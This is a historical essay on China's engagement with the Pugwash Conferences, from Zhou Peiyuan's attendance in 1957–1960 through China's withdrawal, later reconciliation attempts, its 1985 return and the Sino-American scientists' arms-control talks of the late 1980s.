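# China's participation in the Pugwash Conferences, its withdrawal and its return

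## How China came to attend the Pugwash Conferences, 1955–1960

The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs are international meetings at which scientists discuss nuclear weapons and other threats to world security. They began in 1957, when scientists from the United States, the Soviet Union and their allies had few other occasions to discuss these subjects. The People's Republic of China, founded in 1949 and still without a nuclear weapon, had one participant at the first meeting, the theoretical physicist Zhou Peiyuan. He attended four of the first six conferences. China stayed away after 1960 and returned in 1985 with a delegation led by Zhou, who was by then in his eighties.

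The meetings grew out of the Russell–Einstein Manifesto of July 1955. In March 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test had fallen on a Japanese fishing boat, causing alarm, and one of the crew died. In the manifesto, the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the physicist Albert Einstein warned that nuclear weapons put the future of humankind in doubt, and they called for dialogue between East and West. Einstein died before it was published. Another signatory, the physicist Joseph Rotblat, had left the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, in 1944. He and others organised a meeting in Pugwash, a fishing village in Nova Scotia. The steel magnate Cyrus Eaton, who had an estate there, paid the costs.

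The historian John Krige, a reviewer in Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019), *Article Review Forum No. 852*, writes that 22 scientists from ten countries attended. Their names appear in *Participants in Third Pugwash Conference of Nuclear Scientists*, a set of attendance lists in the physicist Leo Szilard's papers. Seven were American (one a law professor), three were Soviet, three were Japanese, and one or two came from each of the other seven countries.

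The organisation had little structure, and *Minding the Gap* (Barrett, 2020) notes that Rotblat later called it "amorphous". A small Continuing Committee ran it between conferences. The committee invited people as individuals, and nobody was supposed to speak for a government. That rule was hard to reconcile with the way China handled its scientists' foreign contacts, and the difficulty was apparent two years before the first conference.

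### The letters to Li Siguang

In 1955 Russell and Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a French physicist and Communist who had signed the manifesto, each wrote about it to the geologist Li Siguang. Li was an obvious person to approach because he was the leading Chinese representative in the World Federation of Scientific Workers, a broadly left-wing international body in which Chinese scientists held senior positions, and both men knew of him through professional networks.

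Neither letter got an answer. Wu (2023), in *China's Cold War Science Diplomacy*, a review of Gordon Barrett's 2022 book of the same title, reports that the letters led to a discussion that reached the office of Premier Zhou Enlai. Foreign Ministry officials held numerous meetings to settle China's position on the manifesto. They and officials in the Chinese Academy of Sciences drafted replies in Li Siguang's name, but months went by and nobody sent one to Russell. Li had no part in the discussions, so his illness during much of that time does not explain the silence.

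China's attendance at Pugwash is a very clear example of what historians call people's diplomacy, the Chinese government's use of nominally unofficial contacts, such as those between scientists, to serve its foreign policy. These contacts were useful to a government that the United States did not recognise and that had no seat at the United Nations. They required people whom foreigners already knew and respected, and a ministry could not find such people among its own staff.

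Most of these people had trained in the West. Wang, in *The Cold War and the Reshaping of Transnational Science in China* (2015), cites a survey of 3,860 Chinese scientists and engineers who returned from foreign study between 1879 and 1949. About two thirds had studied in the United States. In the 1950s the new state was remaking its science on Soviet lines, and by 1954, 93 percent of the staff of the Academy of Sciences were learning Russian. The state distrusted scientists trained in the West but depended on them. Wu's description is harsher, presenting the leading scientists as essential to China's diplomacy but "utterly dispensable" as individuals.

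### Zhou Peiyuan and the first conferences

In 1957 the organisers invited Li to the first conference, as Barrett, in *China's Cold War Science Diplomacy* (2022), records. Beijing sent Zhou Peiyuan.

Zhou earned his doctorate at the California Institute of Technology in 1928 and spent most of his career at Peking University, where he was a physicist, administrator and political figure. He had visited Britain in 1948 and 1950, and he too had a leading role in the World Federation of Scientific Workers. He could talk to Western physicists as a colleague and without an interpreter. He was connected to Premier Zhou Enlai through his work. The premier directed science policy in these years and took a personal interest in who represented Chinese science abroad.

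Barrett's article *China's "People's Diplomacy" and the Pugwash Conferences* (2018), which draws on Chinese archives, finds that high-ranking Communist Party officials were directly involved in choosing the participants. In a passage quoted by Krige, it says that in their choice "political suitability was far more important than specific scientific knowledge". The officials then decided what the scientist was to say and achieve. Zhou received long briefings, which before his trip to Canada in 1957 included a meeting with Zhou Enlai. After he returned, he wrote a confidential report for the Foreign Ministry on his conversations and the backgrounds of the scientists he had spoken with. This gave the ministry information about possible friends as well as an account of the meeting.

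He was not supervised between the briefing and the report. Wu notes that he talked freely to other participants without a team of minders and translators. He was the only Chinese participant at Pugwash in July 1957, at the second conference in Lac Beauport, Quebec, and at the fourth in Baden, Austria, in 1959.

The Lac Beauport conference, held from 31 March to 11 April 1958, had 22 participants, the same number as the first conference. Zhou therefore spent twelve days in a small group that included Szilard, the chemist Linus Pauling, four Soviet scientists and Jerome Wiesner, an electrical engineer from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

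His friendships followed his instructions fairly well. He befriended Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist who had attended the first conference and whom Wu describes as open and sympathetic to socialist causes, and Cecil Powell, a British Nobel laureate in physics who was active in the World Federation of Scientific Workers. Szilard, by contrast, was an American insider in atomic affairs who had no particular attachment to the left and liked to carry proposals between governments on his own initiative. Zhou also reached readers outside the conferences through an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the American magazine that carried much of the Western debate on nuclear weapons.

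He missed two conferences in this period, the third and the fifth. The third met at Kitzbühel and Vienna in September 1958 and was much larger, with twenty Americans and ten Soviets on the list. Barrett's book records concerns in Beijing about that conference. It fell in the middle of the second Taiwan Strait crisis, when Chinese artillery was shelling islands held by the rival Nationalist government, which the United States was backing. The crisis probably had something to do with his absence. China decided whether to attend each conference separately.

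### Moscow, 1960

The sixth conference met in Moscow from 27 November to 5 December 1960. According to the participant list, three others from China joined Zhou this time: Yu Guangyuan, Zhang Wei and Feng Bingfu. Yu worked on science policy in the party's Propaganda Department, and Zhang was an engineer at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The list gives everyone in the group except Feng the title "Professor". The presence of a party official is a sign that Beijing cared or worried more about this meeting than about the earlier ones.

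Barrett's 2018 article describes three purposes that Chinese officials had for the conferences. The first, to win over foreign scientists who might be sympathetic, best fits Zhou's solitary trips of 1957 to 1959. It was also the cheapest, since it meant paying for only one suitable physicist to travel.

China's second aim in attending was to show solidarity with the Soviet Union, and this became prominent at the Moscow conference. The alliance between the two countries was in serious trouble by 1960. Barrett writes that China sent a delegation to keep up the façade of cooperation, although opinion in Beijing had already turned against attending further conferences. China's absence from a conference in the Soviet capital would have revealed the quarrel to every Western participant.

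China's third purpose, which applied only in 1960, was to open an unofficial channel to the incoming American administration. John F. Kennedy had won the presidential election on 8 November, nineteen days before the conference opened. The two governments had no diplomatic relations, and a scientific meeting in an allied capital was one of the few places where a Chinese citizen could talk to people close to the next president without a public announcement.

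The American party had 25 members, four of them Harvard professors, according to the Harvard Crimson (1960). It included Wiesner and the economist Walt Rostow, who both later held posts in Kennedy's White House. Several of the Americans clearly saw themselves as gathering impressions for the new government. *Participants in Third Pugwash Conference of Nuclear Scientists* preserves part of a discussion held after the conference, in which Rostow called it a "high duty of the next administration" to find out how much weight the interest in disarmament carried in Soviet policy. Another speaker worried that "the Chinese business" would complicate matters.

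Wiesner was the obvious person for Zhou to talk to. He had already advised President Eisenhower as a member of the President's Science Advisory Committee, where in 1958 he defended the scientists' right to recommend a nuclear test ban. In 1961 he became Kennedy's science adviser and the committee's chairman. The two men already knew each other. *Controlled Exchanges* (Wang 2019) states that they met at several Pugwash conferences in the 1950s and again in Moscow, and the attendance lists show both men at Lac Beauport.

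It is unclear how far they got in Moscow. The 2018 article refers only to "potentially establishing" a back channel, and that caution seems right. The Chinese file is good evidence of what officials in Beijing hoped for, but not that Wiesner understood himself to be receiving a message or that he passed one on. China left the Continuing Committee's invitations unanswered after Moscow, so if a channel did open, it closed quickly. Zhou and Wiesner renewed their acquaintance fourteen years later, in 1974, when Wiesner, by then back at MIT, visited China. This suggests that Zhou's instructions were not the only basis for their acquaintance.

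### How much freedom the scientists had

Barrett's work has two emphases that are somewhat in tension. The 2018 article emphasizes the state's role. In its account, party leaders chose the scientists, shaped their message and set their objectives, and the episode shows how much governments matter even in relations meant to bypass them. Krige quotes a stronger version of the claim, that China attended to "obscure China's nuclear ambitions" and improve its standing abroad. China was starting its bomb project in these same years.

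In his book, Barrett attributes more independence to the scientists than he did earlier. His chapter *Between Pugwash and the Party-State* (2022) still argues that policymakers expected scientists to act as agents of the state, and that scientists did so much of the time. But because the scientists themselves carried out the in-person meetings overseas, they potentially had some choice in how they behaved and what they reported afterwards. Millwood (2024), in *China's Cold War Science Diplomacy*, another review of the book, finds this persuasive but observes that the book presents men like Zhou and Li mainly as skilled emissaries of the state.

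In the forum by Matthew Evangelista and colleagues, Krige strongly objects to the earlier and harder version. He points out that other participants had national strategies too. Wiesner needed no grooming because he could be counted on to give the views then current in Washington. The West German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker attended as someone Chancellor Adenauer could rely on. Evangelista adds in his introduction that the US State Department sometimes restricted what American scientists could do under Pugwash auspices. Krige also complains that Barrett assumes, without evidence, that the other participants were fooled into taking the Chinese for private individuals.

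Krige is right that no delegation, Western or Chinese, was free of its government. The letters of 1955 are slight evidence against his view of who was fooled, though, since Russell and Joliot-Curie did believe they were writing to an individual. Chinese scientists also stood to lose far more than Western ones. An American who strayed too far from official policy might lose his security clearance and his access, as the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had in 1954. Zhou had reason to be careful even without a minder in the room, because he flew to Nova Scotia in the first weeks of the Anti-Rightist Campaign, in which the party punished hundreds of thousands of people, many of them intellectuals, for criticism it had invited the year before.

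The two emphases can both be correct, because they apply to different moments. Officials had close to full control over anything on paper. They could write Li's letters for him, and leave them unsent, without involving him. A dinner conversation in Quebec was much harder to script. Zhou had to decide for himself which of the other guests to sit with, how warmly to talk, how to answer questions his briefings hadn't covered, and afterwards how much of the conversation to write down.

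It is hard to establish how Zhou used this latitude, partly because his reports to the Foreign Ministry, the fullest Chinese record of his conduct abroad, were written for the people who would decide whether he travelled again. They are therefore unlikely to reveal any departure from his instructions. Wu remarks that the motives of the Chinese scientists in Barrett's book "remain largely enigmas". The papers of the foreigners who met Zhou may be a better guide to what he said, but they are unlikely to show what he thought.

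Zhou's freedom did not extend to deciding whether China should attend. In October 1960, some weeks before he left for Moscow, he and Yu Guangyuan wrote to the party's foreign affairs officials supporting the view that China should stop attending.

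## Why China stopped attending, and the attempts to bring it back, 1960–1981

The letter Zhou Peiyuan and Yu Guangyuan sent on 10 October 1960 endorsed a view already common among Chinese officials. On 2 September, the party group in charge of the national association for science and technology had sent the foreign affairs authorities an assessment of Pugwash that Barrett describes as influential. The assessment is evidence of a growing belief in Beijing that Soviet, American and British interests dominated the conferences, and that they were less useful to China than other international bodies.

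This was an accurate description of who ran Pugwash. In 1958 the Continuing Committee expanded to nine members, three each from the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, according to *Patronage Impossible* (Sachse 2020), a study of the organisation's quarrel with its sponsor Cyrus Eaton. China had no seat, though Chinese scientists sat at the highest level of the World Federation of Scientific Workers. Millwood mentions that the federation relied on Chinese money at first.

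Barrett suspects that Zhou signed the letter because he could see how opinion was changing, and perhaps not because he agreed with it. The Chinese records open to historians contain too little to confirm this, but it is plausible because Zhou made some effort in the 1970s to meet Pugwash people abroad.

One of China's main reasons for attending had been to display unity with the Soviet Union, and this reason also disappeared once the two governments were attacking each other openly. Barrett's chapter *‘Friends and Comrades, We Fight against Imperialism’* (2022) adds that Chinese science diplomacy relied on "united front" work, the practice of courting sympathetic people outside the party, and that this suited the 1950s better than a period of open rivalry with the Soviet Union. Many of the left-wing scientists whom Zhou had cultivated presumably had friends in Moscow too and would not have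 wanted to take sides.

While absent from Pugwash, China remained active in international science. It set up a "Peking Centre" as an Asian hub for the World Federation of Scientific Workers, and it held large scientific meetings in Beijing in 1964 and 1966, aimed mainly at Asia, Africa, Oceania and Latin America. As host, China could choose the guests. Wu notes that the government paid for foreign participants' return flights and that attendance was strong.

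### The quarrel over Cyrus Eaton

Eaton, the steel magnate who had paid for the first two conferences, was popular in Beijing. He had never visited China, but he had called on the United States to recognise its government. In 1956 he had hosted a Chinese scholar from the Peking Institute of Politics and Law at one of his private retreats in Nova Scotia. In July 1960, after receiving the Lenin Peace Prize from the Soviet Union, Eaton attacked American policy towards China in front of reporters.

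Eaton embarrassed the American scientists in Pugwash. He spoke to the press as if the conferences belonged to him, and newspapers took his opinions for theirs. On 13 September 1960 United Press International quoted him as announcing that "his" next conference would meet in Moscow because the State Department refused to let Chinese physicists into the United States. The three American members of the Continuing Committee, Eugene Rabinowitch, Harrison Brown and Bentley Glass, replied in a public letter that Eaton had neither started the conferences nor chosen their topics, and that in future he could come as a guest but could not pay for them. They also rejected his explanation for the venue, saying that nobody had looked into holding the conference in the United States and that the Soviets had offered Moscow because every earlier conference had met in the West.

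Sachse traces the letter to American domestic politics. A presidential campaign was under way, and several American scientists had already pulled out of the Moscow conference for fear of attack at home. The organisers wanted participants the next administration would trust, and Eaton's friendship with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev made such people hard to recruit.

Officials in Beijing saw the same letter as proof of American control. The scientists had disowned a rich American who spoke up for China, just when he was complaining about the exclusion of Chinese physicists. Officials were still citing the affair in 1962 as a sign of "reactionary" American influence. It cannot have caused the original change of mind, because the party assessment came eleven days before the news report, but it made an existing opinion harder to reverse.

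### The test ban and the Chinese bomb

China was also building a nuclear weapon while Pugwash was trying to help end nuclear testing. After the Moscow conference, Jerome Wiesner and other advisers to Kennedy kept meeting their Soviet counterparts at Pugwash, and Sachse credits these contacts with helping the test-ban talks continue through the crises over Berlin and Cuba. The talks led to the Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963, in which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, outer space and under water.

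Premier Zhou Enlai asked Zhu Guangya for a report on the treaty. Zhu, a physicist with a doctorate from the University of Michigan, was the chief organiser of the bomb project and much later took up arms control. He called his report "The Ban on Nuclear Tests Is a Big Scam". As Wang summarises it, Zhu argued that the United States and the Soviet Union had already carried out nearly all the tests they needed and could do the rest underground, which the treaty still allowed. China had not yet tested a bomb, and its first tests would have to be in the atmosphere. Zhu concluded that the treaty's main purpose was to stop China from getting the bomb. He recommended that China learn to test underground as quickly as possible, since underground tests were easier to keep secret, spread less fallout and yielded data that atmospheric tests could not. The government put him in charge of organising the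 underground tests, and atmospheric testing went ahead in the meantime.

Zhu was partly right about the motive, since Kennedy hoped that a test ban might keep China from becoming a nuclear power. But "main purpose" is too strong, because Wang attributes the treaty mainly to Kennedy and Khrushchev rethinking the Cold War after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The treaty was the most substantial diplomatic result to which Pugwash had contributed, and the organiser of China's bomb project considered it a trick against his country.

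China exploded its first atomic bomb in October 1964. It justified the weapon as a way to break the nuclear powers' monopoly. For the same reason, it opposed the negotiations that led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which was meant to stop more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. The test made senior members of Pugwash more eager to have Chinese scientists back, but it also gave Beijing another reason to stay away, since any Chinese participant could now expect questions about the bomb.

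### Unanswered invitations and the Ghana plan

The Continuing Committee kept inviting China and got no replies. In 1962 its secretary-general, Joseph Rotblat, tried writing directly to the premier, Zhou Enlai. Zhou was willing to correspond with Western intellectuals when it suited him. In July 1963 he sent a letter, *I thank you for your interest in a peaceful settlement*, to Bertrand Russell, who feared that the border war between China and India could turn nuclear. China's silence was therefore a policy towards Pugwash rather than a general reluctance to answer foreigners.

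The organisers kept a generous number of places open for China. Pugwash (1965) announced in its *Pugwash Newsletter* a conference on science in developing countries, to open in Addis Ababa that December with about seventy participants. It planned to invite four from China, as many as from Britain and one more than from India. Education and scientific institutions came first on the agenda, and disarmament was one of several items under the last heading, but China still did not return.

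Informal approaches got further, mainly because of Dorothy Hodgkin, an Oxford chemist who had won the 1964 Nobel Prize. She had been to only one Pugwash conference, in London in 1962, and held no office in the organisation. But she had visited China in 1959 with a friendship delegation, and Liao Hongying, a close friend from her student days, was active in the same circles. Her husband Thomas worked for Kwame Nkrumah's government in Ghana, where the Chinese ambassador, Huang Hua, was one of the most influential diplomats.

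In April 1965 Alexander Rich, a biophysicist at MIT, asked Hodgkin for advice. He wanted the next Pugwash conference to meet in Ghana, partly because Chinese scientists might come. When the Continuing Committee chose Addis Ababa instead, Rich proposed a smaller meeting in Ghana built around Chinese participation. Hodgkin put the idea to Huang that summer. Huang was noncommittal but suggested that she speak to Nkrumah, who liked it, and the Ghana Academy of Sciences was willing to host. By September Hodgkin and Bernard Feld, an MIT physicist on the Continuing Committee, had a plan for early 1966. Pugwash scientists would attend, but the meeting would not use the Pugwash name. The committee agreed. Rich had told Hodgkin that the important thing was to get Chinese scientists to attend, and that he was open to almost any format.

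In February 1966 a coup overthrew Nkrumah. The new military government turned away from China, and the Chinese embassy in Accra closed in November. This ended the plan, but Barrett thinks that Beijing would probably have refused anyway. Chinese officials would have recognised the Pugwash names behind an invitation from Ghana. The Americans also wanted to discuss the Chinese bomb and the war in Vietnam, where China was supporting the communist government in Hanoi. Huang's reaction fits this view, since sending Hodgkin on to Nkrumah committed China to nothing.

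### The Cultural Revolution

Later in 1966 even these indirect routes began to close. The Cultural Revolution, Mao Zedong's campaign against supposed enemies in the party and among the educated, lasted until his death in 1976. The Chinese Academy of Sciences shut down, and many leading scientists suffered political attacks and violence. For several years foreign scientists could hardly reach their Chinese colleagues, and friendship with a Western scientist was a liability for a Chinese scientist.

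Zhou Peiyuan fared better than many others in the late 1960s. He was in the most danger in 1972, when he wrote a long article for the *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, supporting Zhou Enlai's favoured reforms to research and universities. Radicals allied with the faction later known as the Gang of Four blocked it because they saw it as an attack on their policies. The article appeared that October in a less prominent paper, and the radicals repeatedly attacked him as a "reactionary".

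The attacks later helped Zhou. After Mao died, the new leadership arrested the Gang of Four and blamed them for the Cultural Revolution. Zhou published a tribute to Mao and then, in January 1977, an article in the *People's Daily* on the damage the Gang had done to theoretical research. He was unusually well placed to write it because the Gang's allies had denounced him in public. Even before Mao's death he had not been entirely out of favour. In the autumn of 1975 he led a delegation of scientists on a month's tour of the United States and met President Gerald Ford at the White House.

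The contacts of the 1970s show that China's objection was specific to Pugwash. Hodgkin visited Zhou in Beijing in 1972, though her record of the trip does not mention what they discussed. Wang notes that until the United States broke off official relations with Taiwan in 1979, the Chinese government preferred to deal with private American organisations and individuals rather than federal agencies. Pugwash was also private, so its Soviet members and its subject matter are more likely to have been the obstacle.

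By 1976 Hodgkin was president of Pugwash, and Martin Kaplan, a retired World Health Organization official who lived in Geneva, was its secretary-general. Zhou had not answered an invitation to the 1977 conference in Munich, and on 8 February 1977 Hodgkin sent him a personal note at Kaplan's request. She decided not to write to Huang Hua, who had become foreign minister, because he and Zhou were "old friends and will certainly discuss the situation".

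Zhou replied within about two weeks. He wrote that the Gang of Four had done great harm to education and that he was too busy repairing it to go abroad that year. The letter repeated the themes of his newspaper articles, and Barrett concludes that officials were involved in writing it. Hodgkin had hoped to bypass the bureaucracy with a private note, but any foreign letter to Zhou was official business, much as Russell's letter to Li Siguang had been in 1955. In practice, Zhou's reply meant that Chinese politics were still too unsettled for China to return to Pugwash. Zhou was in his seventies, but he led an educational delegation to Washington the following year, so his age was evidently not the obstacle.

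### Vietnam and Cambodia, 1979

The next attempt began with a Soviet letter criticizing China. Vietnam, now a Soviet ally, had invaded Cambodia in December 1978, and China, Cambodia's ally, had invaded northern Vietnam in February 1979. Moisei Markov, who chaired the Soviet Pugwash Committee, wrote to Hodgkin, Kaplan and Feld to urge an appeal to the Chinese government. He added, in a passage Barrett quotes, that the beliefs of China's leaders were wholly at odds with everything Pugwash stood for.

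The three did not want either side to use them, so they proposed instead that scientists from China, Vietnam, the United States and the Soviet Union meet in London, with Zhou and Rotblat among them. They cabled Zhou in March, and he answered that Cambodian scientists must take part. Kaplan, Feld and the physicist Victor Weisskopf wrote a fuller letter accepting this condition and suggesting wider unofficial discussions among scientists from China, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. An MIT colleague, Herman Feshbach, carried it to Beijing in April.

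The plan was already in trouble. Raymond Aubrac, a French engineer who had been close to the Vietnamese leader Ho Chi Minh, had arranged an approach to Vietnam's ambassador in Paris, who said that Chinese troops must first leave Vietnamese territory. In May Zhou rejected the wider discussions "lest they divert our attention" and insisted that any meeting deal only with the conflict between Vietnam and Cambodia. That would have put Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia on the agenda but left out China's invasion of Vietnam. Each side wanted its main demand met before talks began, and the organisers had nothing to offer in exchange. Their proposal for wider discussions probably did harm too, because it added a broad agenda to an already delicate request.

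### The conversation at CERN

That summer Zhou travelled to Europe, where Pugwash members could talk to him without sending a letter through Beijing. In June he attended a conference on general relativity in Trieste, and met the physicist Abdus Salam and Weisskopf, whom he had known since the first Pugwash conference. His daughter, who was with him, later recalled that he was disappointed that Kaplan had learned of the trip too late to come.

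In July Zhou was in Geneva with a group of senior Chinese scientists to arrange exchanges with CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. On 13 July he was having lunch in the canteen with a party that included Weisskopf when Kaplan came by, as if by chance, and Weisskopf introduced them. Zhou drew Kaplan aside, ostensibly to explain that his schedule left no time for a meeting. They talked for less than eight minutes, about Southeast Asia and China's relations with Pugwash.

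Kaplan wrote in a summary for his colleagues that Zhou had told him China's immediate return would cause great difficulties for the host country and the officers of Pugwash. China might, however, soon come back to one of the large conferences. Zhou said small meetings on a set dispute, such as the one they had just tried to arrange, were unlikely to attract Chinese scientists because they were about a dispute. He thought it would be better to talk informally at large physics conferences, preferably between two countries at a time, either China and the United States or China and Britain.

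The advice made political sense. China was sending more and more scientists to the West, and officials in Beijing could approve a trip to a physics conference without also approving a discussion of Cambodia. Bilateral talks with Americans or Britons would also leave out the Soviets, whose hostility was probably one of the difficulties Zhou had in mind.

Kaplan's summary is the best evidence that Zhou privately wanted China to return. It is one man's account of a short conversation, but Kaplan wrote it for colleagues who needed to know where they stood, and he had little reason to embellish it. Zhou was notably cautious for one of the most senior scientists in China, since even while abroad on official business he wanted a pretext for a few minutes alone with the secretary-general of Pugwash.

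Kaplan and his colleagues took "soon" literally and hoped to see Chinese scientists at the conference of August 1980, but none came. For 1981 the Canadian Pugwash Group, which was to host the conference in Banff, offered to pay for hotels and meals and to contribute to the fares of scientists from developing countries. In January 1981 Kaplan reminded Zhou that he had attended the first two conferences, both in Canada, and suggested that Canada would be a fitting place to return. Nothing came of the invitation, which offered money and appealed to old memories but did not address the political obstacles Zhou had described at CERN. China and the Soviet Union did not begin to repair their relations until 1982.

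## China's return in 1985 and its arms control bodies

Relations between China and the Soviet Union improved after 1982, which removed one of the difficulties Zhou Peiyuan probably had in mind when he spoke to Martin Kaplan at CERN. Barrett suggests that by 1985 Chinese scientists could expect a warmer reception.

China was also taking its first steps in arms control. At the United Nations in June 1982, it called on the United States and the Soviet Union to halve their nuclear arsenals, and in the early 1980s it joined the Outer Space Treaty, which bans weapons of mass destruction in orbit. But it had signed neither the Non-Proliferation Treaty nor the 1963 test ban. Li Chang He, who headed the Foreign Ministry's disarmament section, explained why to Jeremy Stone, director of the Federation of American Scientists, which lobbies for arms control. According to Stone's *FAS Reopens Dialogue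 with China* (1986), Li objected that the superpowers had failed to disarm as the Non-Proliferation Treaty required, and that they had been insincere about the test ban. China had not tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere for five or six years, but it had not promised to stop.

China returned in 1985 specifically because of a publicity campaign. The United Nations had declared 1986 the International Year of Peace, and China held peace events the year before. In May 1985 Zhou became a deputy director of the Chinese organising committee. He had more political standing than ever. He had been a vice chairman of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, the national advisory chamber, since 1980. He also led the China Association for Science and Technology, the successor to the association whose party group had written the damaging assessment of Pugwash in September 1960.

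### The peace association

On 1 June 1985, 21 organisations founded the Chinese People's Association for Peace and Disarmament (CPAPD), with Zhou as its first president. The founders included the national federations of trade unions, youth, students and women, and the Buddhist, Taoist and Islamic associations. Stone remarked that Zhou now presided over a coalition containing half the Chinese population.

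CPAPD called itself non-governmental, but it had links to the State Council, China's cabinet. The member that organised it, the Chinese Association for International Understanding, had ties to the Communist Party's main foreign affairs body, the International Liaison Department. The two associations had offices in the same wing of a Beijing guest house. An international conference on "Safeguarding World Peace" took place in Beijing within two days of CPAPD's founding.

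The association gave people's diplomacy on disarmament a permanent office. In the 1950s officials had prepared one physicist for each trip as it came up, and in the 1970s Dorothy Hodgkin and Kaplan had to write to Zhou personally, with no assurance of a reply. Foreigners could now write to the association, which had staff responsible for answering them.

Stone and his colleague John Holdren, a physicist who chaired the federation, were among the first to use it, in January 1986. Stone described the banquets as part of a "peace offensive" in which high-ranking hosts sometimes offered only banalities about peace and friendship. But the hosts also gathered about 25 people to hear the two Americans, including researchers from institutes close to the defence and foreign ministries. The first questioner, from the party's foreign policy section, asked six questions at once, three of them about the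 American plan for missile defences in space. At dinner Zhou asked whether the federation's exchanges with Soviet scientists had produced "concrete results".

### Campinas

The thirty-fifth Pugwash conference met in Campinas, Brazil, from 3 to 8 July 1985. Zhou brought two colleagues, Huang Zuqia and Zhu Shanqing. Huang, a theoretical physicist, had helped develop China's hydrogen bomb. Zhu came from the Association for International Understanding and so represented the peace campaign and, less visibly, the party. The Chinese embassy in Brazil sent an observer.

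Hodgkin, as president, welcomed Zhou as someone who had attended the first conference, and Zhou was one of the speakers on the thirtieth anniversary of the Russell–Einstein Manifesto. Beijing had not replied to the manifesto in 1955, and Zhou's speech had little to do with it. He set out China's opposition to biological weapons and to weapons in space, and its policy of no first use, a pledge never to use nuclear weapons unless attacked with them. He repeated the 1964 argument that China had built the bomb to break the superpowers' monopoly. As further proof of peaceful intentions, he cited the negotiations with Britain over Hong Kong and a plan, announced the month before, to demobilise a million soldiers.

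Barrett considers the speech a statement of Chinese policy, and nothing in his summary of it departs from the official position. The speech is therefore poor evidence of what Zhou himself thought.

The Pugwash Council, by now the organisation's governing body, offered Zhou a seat but at first got no direct reply. Kaplan asked Hodgkin, who was about to visit China that autumn, to remind Zhou of the offer and of an invitation for four Chinese participants to attend the 1986 conference. China then accepted both. The seat gave China a place in the leadership, which it had lacked in 1960. China hosted a Pugwash symposium on security in Asia and the Pacific in 1988 and the forty-first conference, in Beijing, in 1991. Zhou, close to ninety, helped to organise the Beijing conference. He died in 1993.

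In both 1957 and 1985, Zhou attended as part of a wider peace campaign run by the party and the state. Barrett finds the second engagement much more durable and attributes this to China's change from an aspiring nuclear power in 1957 to one with an established arsenal and a rising position in the world by 1985. It probably also helped that China was no longer attending partly to show solidarity with Moscow.

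### Panofsky and the bomb designers

Unlike Huang Zuqia, who attended the Campinas conference, most of the people who had built China's bomb came to arms control through the US National Academy of Sciences. In 1980 the academy founded a Committee on International Security and Arms Control (CISAC), which held private talks with Soviet scientists. Its chairman, Wolfgang Panofsky, was a particle physicist who had worked on the Manhattan Project. He officially advised the Chinese government on the particle collider it was building in Beijing, so he had a reason to visit and was well respected there.

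Panofsky still had trouble finding anyone to talk to. Wang, whose account draws on Panofsky's diaries, reports that the Chinese Academy of Sciences at first replied that it was a civilian institution and not the proper partner. The presidents of the two academies eventually arranged a meeting for 23 May 1988 at the Institute for High Energy Physics in Beijing. Panofsky saw the guest list five days beforehand and called it "somewhat frightening" in his diary. About thirty scientists and defence analysts came, including Yu Min, the chief designer of the Chinese hydrogen bomb, and Cheng Kaijia, a chief architect of the nuclear tests. The only other American there was an undergraduate Panofsky had recruited to take notes.

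The weapons scientists had a professional reason to attend. In 1986 Deng Xiaoping, China's leader, overruled the heads of the weapons programme and decided to end atmospheric testing. Zhu Guangya had organised the bomb project and written the 1963 report against the test ban. He and his colleagues concluded that foreign pressure could change their work without warning, and they expected the United States to push next for a ban on all tests. Wang acknowledges that some of them may also have wanted arms control for its own sake.

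Zhu and Zhou Peiyuan were both on the list but did not come. Zhu's absence was no surprise, since he was still a senior official in the weapons programme, but Zhou's absence puzzled Panofsky. Wang guesses that China divided its disarmament work, with Zhou handling the public side and Zhu's people the secret side.

Panofsky needed Zhu's consent to go on, and approached him through T. D. Lee, a Nobel laureate in physics at Columbia University. In 1946 the Nationalist government had sent Lee and Zhu to the United States in a small group of students to learn how to make atomic bombs. Lee arranged a lunch for 24 May, at which Zhu mentioned "political sensitivity" and then said he would do his best. Lee also wrote to Nie Rongzhen, an old marshal with influence over nuclear policy, to vouch for Panofsky's goodwill, pointing out that Panofsky had come to work in Beijing three months after heart surgery.

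Hu Side, a weapons scientist who later headed the Chinese nuclear weapons academy, described the Chinese side of this in 2012, after Zhu's death. Zhu had needed clearance from the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. When a CISAC delegation came for the first formal meeting, on 7 and 8 October 1988, six Chinese specialists met with it and reported to Zhu every night. He suggested questions for them to ask and opinions to express. At the closing banquet, Panofsky sat next to Zhu and tried to tell him about the talks, but Zhu seemed uninterested in the details, presumably because he had already heard them.

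### Two unequal committees

In 1991 Zhu became chairman of the Chinese Scientists' Group on Arms Control (CSGAC), a permanent counterpart to CISAC. The defence science commission where he worked sponsored the group at first. Zhou's peace association, CPAPD, later took over as sponsor, so it hosted both the private channel and the public one.

The Chinese had worried about money from the start. Their first question to Panofsky in May 1988 was where CISAC's budget came from, and he answered that it came entirely from private foundations and the committee's own accumulated funds. China had no such foundations. One participant pointed out that if the government paid, they would not be speaking as independent scientists, "and you wouldn't want that, would you?" Panofsky replied that he had the same imbalance with the Soviets and that informal talks were still worth having. Zhu later declined to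 seek money from foreign foundations, so the government paid.

The members of CISAC and CSGAC differed more in employment than in background. CISAC's members included a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory and a former chief of staff of the US Air Force. The committee briefed the State Department before and after its trips, but it was private, and Panofsky had no responsibility for American weapons. Every member of CSGAC worked for the Chinese government, and its chairman was helping to run the weapons programme.

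This affected what people could say. Panofsky told the May meeting that American nuclear doctrine had driven up the number of warheads and that cutting them to a quarter would make little difference. Several Chinese speakers explained their government's policy, and nobody questioned it.

One Chinese participant said that China preferred a quota of tests for each country to a complete ban, because it needed tests to check that its weapons worked. In October, Hu argued that limiting tests to ten kilotons would mean little, because the hard part of a hydrogen bomb is the primary, the smaller bomb that sets it off, which usually yields less than ten kilotons. Officially, China would join arms control talks only after the superpowers had made deep cuts and stopped testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In private that October, Chinese participants told the Americans that this position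 had softened considerably.

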